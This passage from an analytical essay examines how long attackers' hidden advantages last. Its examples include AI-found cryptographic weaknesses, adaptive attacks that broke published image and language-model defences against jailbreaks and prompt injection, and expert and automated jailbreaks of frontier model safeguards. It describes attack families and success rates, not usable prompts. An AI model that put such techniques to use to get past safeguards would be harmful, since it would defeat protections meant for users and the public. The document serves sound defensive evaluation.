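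Other evidence points to shorter leads. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software such as Android and the Chrome and Firefox browsers. It estimated that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, about three times Ablon and Bogart's rate. Both estimates could be right for their own samples, because many researchers hunt for browser bugs, often for rewards, whereas a private stockpile consists of flaws that its owner expects to stay hidden.

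Neither study measures quite what a developer worried about hidden attackers needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart counted how often flaws became public, while critics of stockpiling want to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret.

### The disclosures of December 2026

In December 2026 the public learned of a secret lead while it still existed. On December 2, NSA (2026) advised the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing AI companies' private disclosures of discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) issued a *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances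 "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The agencies didn't name the systems at risk. Some early coverage, such as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), tied the warning to Anthropic's lattice results. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Those experts could judge only the public evidence.

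Anthropic and OpenAI followed with their joint statement on December 5. They had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", with their unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies' own lead over the public is therefore probably a matter of months so far, and it will grow until somebody publishes.

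Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, started from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to remove. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Valsorda's conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that a source told Schneier somebody had broken P-256, one of these curves. But cryptographers call a system broken when an attack takes less work than the system was designed to require, even if the attack is too impractical to run. The NSA's list is also weak evidence. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not describe the listed algorithms as weakened, and that none of them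 were approved for national security systems anyway.

The agencies' reassurance is compatible with two situations. The attacks may take more resources than anyone has, in which case users have time even if the methods leak. Or they may be feasible but known only to a few companies and governments, in which case safety depends on how soon someone else finds them. The companies' separate discoveries are a reason for concern in the second case. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but if they had, rediscovery took only months, and developers elsewhere are building similar models.

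Someone may also have found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and the last American codebreaking successes that historians can describe in detail date from the Second World War. Koblitz and Miller proposed elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985, so if Valsorda is right, public researchers missed the attack for four decades. A secret attacker's lead could be anywhere from zero to most of that time.

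Defenders can't fully recover from such a lead by replacing the broken system, because new encryption protects only new messages. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and called for new projections of how long older encryption will stay adequate. Lenstra and Verheul's forecast was such a projection, extrapolated from published attacks.

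Published attacks may become a poorer guide to what secret attackers can do. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for AI work on cryptography and a first look at the findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The NSA disputes that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). If the agency gets a first look, it could know of an attack months or years before the system's users do.

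### How often does an unbroken system turn out to be breakable?

Attackers can have a secret lead only where a system looks secure but isn't. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) measured how common such systems were among the 69 designs that NIST posted in 2017 as candidates for its post-quantum standards. Bernstein counted a design as broken if public research showed that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, and counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

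When Bernstein announced the results in November 2023, 48% of the 69 designs were broken. The share was 25% among designs that had survived the competition's first round, which ended in January 2019, and 36% among those that NIST picked for the second round, so selection by experts hadn't produced a safer group. One possible reason is that cryptanalysts concentrated on NIST's picks and so found more of their flaws.

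The 25% can serve as a prior, a probability to start from before looking at the details of a particular system. For a new design of the same kind that has just survived its first year of public attack, the odds that someone will publish a break within about five years are roughly one to three. Evidence then shifts the odds, as in Kaur's calculations. If a further review would expose half of the designs that would be broken in that time, passing it halves the odds to one to six, a probability of about 14%.

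But this is the chance that somebody finds and publishes a break, whereas a secret attacker needs only that a break exists. Let r be the share of apparently sound designs that researchers later broke, and d the share of breakable designs that their work had exposed by then. The share that was breakable from the start is r/d, and the chance that a design still standing is breakable is

(r/d − r) / (1 − r).

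With r at 25%, the answer depends almost entirely on d.

| Share of breakable designs exposed so far (d) | Share breakable from the start | Chance that a surviving design is breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody knows d for these designs, although methods such as capture-recapture, which compares what separate searchers find, can sometimes estimate it. Bernstein warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones. The bottom row corresponds to a model Bernstein discusses, in which every system can be broken given enough time. Bernstein objects that no result could count against this model, since its supporters can say of any unbroken system that nobody has searched for long enough.

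The prior also depends on which systems one compares. NIST's candidates were mostly young designs, and a break of the smallest version may remove only a few bits of security. A one-in-four prior would be far too pessimistic for AES after more than 25 years of study. It would also be wrong to base the prior on designs that have just passed a selection. Selectors exclude designs they know to be broken, so the survivors have no known breaks on the day of the decision. This was true of SIKE when NIST advanced it in July 2022. It will also be true of an AI system whose developer fixes every jailbreak it knows of before release.

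### Leads that nobody has revealed

Historians can measure a secret attacker's lead only after it has ended, and longer leads are less likely to have ended. Suppose one secret attack began each year from 2007 to 2026, and half of the leads last five years and half last thirty. The true average is 17.5 years, but by the end of 2026 only five-year leads would have ended, so the average of the known cases would be five years.

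An agency may keep its lead secret even after the public catches up. Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before its public invention, and GCHQ acknowledged this only in 1997. His work was a new kind of cipher rather than an attack, but agencies have at least as much reason to hide attacks.

Software studies can have the same problem. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a method that starts from publicly disclosed flaws and searches old antivirus records for files that exploited them before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş used this method in *Before We Knew It* (2012) and found that such attacks lasted 312 days on average. That figure excludes flaws that were never disclosed. Ablon and Bogart's sample included flaws that were still secret, and their average was about eight times as long. Some of the difference must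 arise because the 312-day figure covers only flaws used in attacks, and each use risks exposing the flaw. Ablon and Bogart's sample was also small and may not have been typical of other stockpiles.

Researchers' caution also tends to skew the record of published attacks toward those that endanger fewer users. Anthropic, for example, published its attack on HAWK, which nobody had deployed, but withheld the weaknesses it found in systems that people rely on.

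Other biases make secret attackers look stronger than they are. People remember the DES story because the lead was so long, and agencies don't announce that they spent ten years on a cipher without breaking it. The 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis is therefore a poor estimate of a typical lead, but it isn't an upper limit either.

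## How often have published AI defences fallen to later attacks?

Within six years, cryptographers had broken about half of the 69 designs that Bernstein counted. Published AI defences have a worse record. Several teams have taken a group of defences, attacked each one hard and compared their results with those in the original papers. The difference directly measures part of the gap.

### Image classifiers

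Papers on image classifiers report robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker alters them. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most attacks follow the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes would most increase the classifier's error.

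*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences at that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or too unstable to follow. By estimating the gradient another way, the paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy for the six fell to between 0% and 9%, although the papers proposing them had claimed high robustness.

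An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested, whereas a static attack is a fixed set of inputs or a fixed recipe. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then took thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. Their designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

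Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead ran the same four attacks on every model without any tuning. Their package, AutoAttack, counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one of 49 models from recent papers. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Using different kinds of attack mattered a great deal, as one model had 89% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second.

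Even AutoAttack can be too weak. The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which deliberately scrambles the gradient, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and a longer run of two of AutoAttack's component attacks reduced it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced another version of the defence to 0.16%.

### Collapse and slow erosion

The drops in accuracy under attack fall into two groups. The median loss among the 46 models in Croce and Hein's main results was about four percentage points. Of these models, 34 lost less than seven points, one lost between seven and eleven, and eleven lost more than that. Four of those eleven ended below 1% accuracy, no better than a model with no defence, while the other seven kept between 18% and 44%.

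Most models that held up used adversarial training, which creates new attacks on the model throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *cifar10 challenge*, trained one such model, invited the public to attack it and kept a list of the best results, which later papers extended.

| Date | Source of the result | Robust accuracy |
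|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Madry and colleagues' own attack | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | Zheng's entry in the challenge | 44.71% |
| October 2019 | Gowal and colleagues | 44.03% |
| March 2020 | Croce and Hein (AutoAttack) | 44.04% |
| April 2026 | RobustBench leaderboard | 44.04% |

The model lost 2.3 points in the first eight months and another 0.7 by the time *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) appeared. The listed figure didn't fall further in the next six and a half years. (The difference between 44.03% and 44.04% is one image in 10,000.) AES also had an early loss followed by a long period in which attackers made little progress. Although the model's figure has been stable, the model still gets more than half the images wrong under attack.

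Newer models do better. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and Madry's model ranked 79th.

The RobustBench leaderboard also records any stronger attack that someone has found. For example, MeanSparse, a processing step that designers can add to an existing model, seemed to raise the leading model's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the extra step lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly worse than without MeanSparse. On a harder set of images, the score similarly seemed to rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, then fell to 42.25%. The entry with the highest score under a standard attack may well be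 the one that the attack is least suited to testing.

### Twelve language-model defences

By 2025, many researchers working on language models had gone back to static tests. They took prompts that had worked on older models, showed that their defence stopped them, and reported an attack success rate near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve of these defences and attacked each one adaptively. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

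The team used four families of attack. Gradient methods, adapted from attacks on image classifiers, work poorly on text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that get closer to success. Search methods keep a pool of promising prompts and have a language model revise them based on how the target responded. In the fourth family, people devised the attacks themselves.

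| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
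| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a hidden test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

The figures aren't comparable from row to row, because each defence faced the tests its designers had chosen, and some results come from different underlying models. But the changes from the original figures are far too large for these differences to explain. MetaSecAlign's designers, for example, had reported a 2% attack success rate. The attacking team also checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm they weren't exploiting the automatic grader. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) supports one of the results, noting that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making three changes to an attack from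 the defence's original evaluation.

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time under every defence, but it also succeeded 0% of the time with no defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model. In Kaur's terms, the static test had failed its positive control, so its 0% scores were no evidence that a defence worked.

Some defences helped a little. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%. The attack worked better when the search was given information about the defence. MELON let through 76% of attacks when the search had no such information and 95% when it had a full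 description of MELON.

### People and automated attackers

In the team's online competition, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and each challenge was defeated by at least one person. In the 29 scenarios where the search attack was also tested, it succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries each, while people succeeded in all 29.

This comparison somewhat favours the human participants, because it compares everyone who tried a scenario with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Only 1.1% worked in the challenge where MELON protected GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. A red team that reported its average success rate would have made the defence look strong, even though an attacker needs only one successful attempt.

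Simple algorithms had long been better than people at attacking image classifiers, but people still designed the stronger attacks on language models in October 2025. AI systems have since become much better at designing attacks. In early 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) described breaking published image defences without human help as hard but feasible for language models. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI research agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though these attacks require full access to the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that defenders' resistance to prompt injection falls as the attacking model becomes more capable. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but that conclusion looks much weaker now.

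### Weak testing or missing inventions?

The gap has two parts. Let P(B) be the highest success rate that anyone could reach within budget B by adapting published methods. Then

W(B) − M(B) = [P(B) − M(B)] + [W(B) − P(B)].

A defence can look stronger than it is because it was tested weakly or because the methods that would break it are unpublished. Nasr and colleagues say that they proposed no fundamentally new attack and that existing ideas were sufficient when applied with care and enough computing. Tramèr and colleagues said much the same about image defences. Both studies therefore mainly measured the effect of weak testing, and they provide almost no evidence about unpublished methods.

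The division isn't exact, because part of the increase for the older defences came from better tools. The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompts, and no comparable model was available when Spotlighting was published in March 2024. Even so, most of the first bracket was avoidable, since the designers could have attacked their own defences much harder.

Attacks described as adaptive can differ in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model and found that the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Its adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates between 71% and 96% against those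 three. The two studies used different target models, so attacker effort is only one possible explanation for the gap.

Some defences fail only after many attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in campaigns of 500 rounds, the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have missed these failures.

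### What discount does a new defence deserve?

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that a new defence will break when its paper reports a low attack success rate and nobody else has tested it. If s out of n similar defences have broken, the chance that the next one will break is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences, at least partly, which gives 73%. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen of thirteen, and Nasr and colleagues broke twelve of twelve, which each give 93%.

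These figures could be too high, because researchers tend to attack defences that look breakable and seldom publish failed attacks. This is least likely to have skewed the 2018 study, which included every defence that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, but they reported results for all of them. Croce and Hein tested whatever models they could obtain, and only 13 of their 49 lost more than ten points. But many of those models used adversarial training, which had already proved durable. Several research groups also didn't reply or couldn't supply a model, and their defences may have been weaker than average.

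A common reply to the objection is that the failures span many techniques, so the record doesn't come from repeated attacks on one fragile idea. Researchers have broken image defences that hide gradients, add randomness or combine several models, and language-model defences that use prompts, training, filters and hidden tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which Zhan and colleagues got past eight published prompt-injection defences more than half the time.

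The reply is weaker than it looks, though, because nearly all the broken language-model defences depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, since their attack was bound to fail against such systems in most of the scenarios. Their result of twelve defences broken out of twelve therefore doesn't cover defences of that kind, which can sometimes support a proved limit on what an attacker can achieve.

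Other defences that work outside the model have also done better so far. In the 500-round campaigns, a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that restricts a model's actions from outside and measured success rates of 4.2% for static attacks and 2.6% for adaptive ones. Both results are encouraging, but the second test was small, and both defences have faced far less scrutiny than Madry's model.

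For a new defence that depends on a model's judgement, an 80% chance of collapse seems a reasonable starting point. Suppose a vendor offers Larch a filter that, according to its paper, cuts attack success from 90% to 2%. If the filter collapses, success returns to 90%. If it only erodes, success might rise to 5%. The expected rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%.

Doubling or tripling the reported 2% would miss almost all of the risk. The average also describes neither outcome well, so Larch should plan for both and try to find out which one it faces.

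An independent red team is the best way to find out whether the filter will collapse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the team breaks 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break the filter, the odds of collapse fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The expected success rate also falls to about 31%. Tests by the filter's own designers deserve much less weight, because nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed some kind of adaptive test.

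Small differences between language-model tests also deserve little weight. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports success rates from 71% to 85% for one attack on one model under several reasonable settings. Sampling error adds to this variation. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. With this much noise, a test can still show that a defence has collapsed, but it couldn't detect a three-point drop like the one researchers measured in Madry's model using 10,000 images.

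Some recent papers are more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on its prompt-injection defence made no progress, but says this failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims robustness only against static attacks.

*AttriGuard* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack built by its own designers, with 200 queries per target, succeeded on four of 61 targets (6.56%). Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of up to about 16%. The designers also extended the test to 500 queries and confirmed that their attack was responding to the defence. This is better evidence than most of the twelve defences had at publication, but the same kind of evidence proved unreliable for all thirteen defences re-tested in 2020. Until an independent team has made a serious attempt to break AttriGuard, anyone relying on it should allow for the possibility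 that a later attack will succeed far more often.

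## How have the safeguards of released AI models held up?

Most of the broken defences were research designs that their creators had tested too weakly. The developers of leading AI models can afford much more testing, and they pay outsiders to attack their safeguards for hundreds or thousands of hours before a release. Government testers, independent researchers and the public then attack the same models, or closely related ones, with different skills, budgets and access. The results of these later attacks give some idea of what the earlier tests missed.

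### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains to catch dangerous requests and answers, originally about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large tests by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

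The prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version. Of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with the lighter version. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a model protected by the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

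These results are consistent with each other. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once per 3,700 hours of work, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time. At 95% confidence, finding none in 3,000 hours rules out only rates higher than about one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The public put in more than 500 hours a day, so the first test did not rule out that a public challenge would produce a universal jailbreak within two days.

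This calculation wrongly treats every hour as equally productive and both tests as equally hard. An automatic grader told the public participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in a live product.

A year later, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported automated universal jailbreaks that cost about $330 to produce against Constitutional Classifiers and $210 against the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5. The OpenAI accounts used were exempt from bans. Both figures exclude the cost of the months spent developing the method, so they apply only to someone who already has it.

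### Expert hours

Specialists at UK AISI pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For two systems released six months apart, the time rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The specialists used a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the earlier system but needed a new attack for the later one.

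AISI has since tested models whose developers worry most about users getting help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

OpenAI described the safeguards on its next model family, GPT-5.6, as "our most robust yet". According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published test results, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. AISI had extensive grey-box access, meaning it had some inside information that ordinary users lack. AISI's interim findings on Claude Fable 5 appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with the model.

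| System | Type of request | Expert time | What AISI achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyberattack | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
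| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyberattack | About two more days | Some steps of longer tasks, unreliably |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyberattack | Hours, for some attacks | Universal jailbreak in every round |

These times can't be read as a trend, because the type of request and the access both change partway through. AISI also warned that its times for Fable 5 don't measure the model's relative robustness, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

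Even on a single date, the times vary widely with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A long, unsuccessful attack on a model's biology safeguards therefore provides little evidence about its other safeguards. More capable models also do not necessarily have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and it attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

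### Claude Fable 5 before and after release

In Anthropic's main public test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, participants attacked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, protected by a similar set of safeguards. A smaller private competition tested Fable 5 itself. SC Media reported that the public competition drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, though it did produce two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. The private competition produced none from 2,000 submissions.

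By the same calculation as before, 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak show only that finding one takes at least about 330 hours on average. The result also depends heavily on who is testing. One unnamed partner tried single-message requests related to cyberattacks on the launch version of Fable 5, and the model complied with none. AISI tested the launch version of the safeguards and found a jailbreak for such requests within a few hours. If Anthropic had hired only the first team, the safeguards would have looked much stronger.

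Based on its tests, Anthropic expected the safeguards to last "several days" under continuous attack by top experts, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. AISI's interim results, from a little over two days of work, neither confirmed nor contradicted this forecast.

On June 30, three weeks after Fable 5's release, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of the model. The public had been able to attack it for only about three days, because the suspension covered most of that time. Specialists kept testing during the suspension, but the absence of a known universal jailbreak is still much weaker evidence than it would be after three full weeks of public access.

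Whether the safeguards failed within those three days depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It describes a jailbreak as minor if it only gets through requests in that margin, and as narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. It classed the method that Amazon's researchers reported as minor. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

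An attack that reaches only this band can warn defenders before it causes harm, much as attacks on shortened versions of a cipher warn cryptographers. But nobody can measure how far a minor jailbreak of Fable 5 is from a universal one.

Outsiders can't check some claims of successful attacks. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A universal jailbreak announced in July 2026 also appears to remain unconfirmed, because its finder withheld the method. Withholding it was probably the responsible choice, but it leaves the public record of the best known attack unchanged.

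### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 compares four models by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal attack on each. An attack is universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. To calculate these costs, FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that generates attacks automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under the same conditions. The figures assume that the attacker uses this toolkit.

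In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI put the cost of a Grok 4.5 jailbreak at $58 for one that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked only in the cyber domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

In the simplest calculation, the expected price of finding a universal attack is the cost of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are universal. If a test costs $1 and one candidate in 58 is universal, the expected price is $58. If no tested candidate is universal, the share is unknown, and the tests can support only a lower limit on the price. That limit applies only to this toolkit, and FAR.AI held back some attacks it knew of.

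The headline prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. If an expert found ten times as many among the same number of candidates, the price would fall to a tenth. This adjustment doesn't work for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the number of universal jailbreaks found was zero. The results therefore don't show how far below $14,000 an expert might bring the price.

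AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that a strong attacker could develop a universal jailbreak for well under $14,000. Some of AISI's took hours to develop, and $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of work at a consultant's rate of $200 an hour. AISI had better access than the attacker FAR.AI assumed, and OpenAI may have blocked AISI's methods before FAR.AI began testing. Even so, FAR.AI's July result of "no universal jailbreak found" meant that one toolkit had failed against a model family that AISI had repeatedly broken shortly before.

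An attacker can also switch to a less capable model with weaker safeguards. If Grok 4.5 can answer a dangerous question as well as Fable 5 can, Fable 5's stronger safeguards don't keep the attacker from getting the answer. Strong safeguards therefore matter most for help that only the most capable models can give.

### One key for many locks, or a key for each

Another study of Fable 5, begun in June 2026, seems at first to contradict FAR.AI's result. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) later revised the study with a stricter panel of judges and added Fable 5.1. In the revised figures, the strongest attack on Fable 5 succeeded for 393 requests (5.02%).

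Both results can hold because the researchers counted different things. Let x(a, r) be 1 if attack a gets request r answered, and 0 if it doesn't. FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on most requests, so its measure is

U = the maximum, over attacks, of the average of x(a, r) over requests.

Franco's attacks searched for a separate way into each request. With enough searching, the success rate would approach

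R = the average, over requests, of the maximum of x(a, r) over attacks.

For any fixed set of attacks and requests, U can't exceed R, but R can be far larger. Suppose Larch's red team finds a different prompt for each of the 100 forbidden requests, and each prompt works only on its own request. Then R is 100%, because every request has a prompt that works, while U is only 1%. FAR.AI's finding that no attack reached 75% in a domain therefore doesn't put an upper limit on R. Franco's 5.02% may also understate R, because each search was short and more attempts could raise the rate.

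The subjects differ too, because Fable 5's additional safeguards cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Franco's requests also included hate speech, fraud and misinformation. The two attacks that Franco ran in full against all three models had an overall success rate of 2.72% against Fable 5, but the rate was 21.7% for misinformation and 0.28% (four successes) for cybersecurity. Both studies found Fable 5 hard to break in cybersecurity, the domain they both examined most directly.

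The relevant measure depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants one piece of convincing misinformation needs a single success and can choose the easiest request, so R is closer to their chances. Someone planning a cyberattack with twenty linked steps would need twenty separate jailbreaks, or one that works throughout, so U is closer to theirs. A safety case that reports only one of these measures leaves out a plausible threat.

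The word "universal" also has several meanings. Anthropic's 2025 challenge required one jailbreak to work on all eight questions, while FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters would require seven. Two participants in the challenge passed seven questions but not the eighth. If either had used a single method throughout, it would have counted as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

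### What counts as a harmful answer

Testers must also decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count. Franco had five AI models from different companies judge each apparent success, and counted it if at least four agreed. Changing that rule changes the results considerably.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
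| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The attack success rate for Fable 5 varies more than fivefold depending on the rule, although the attacks and answers are the same in every row. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three models under every rule, but the order of the other two, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, changes. The study's first version used three judges, one of which approved almost everything and in effect decided the vote. With those judges, the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 had a success rate of about 11%, compared with 8.5% under the stricter panel.

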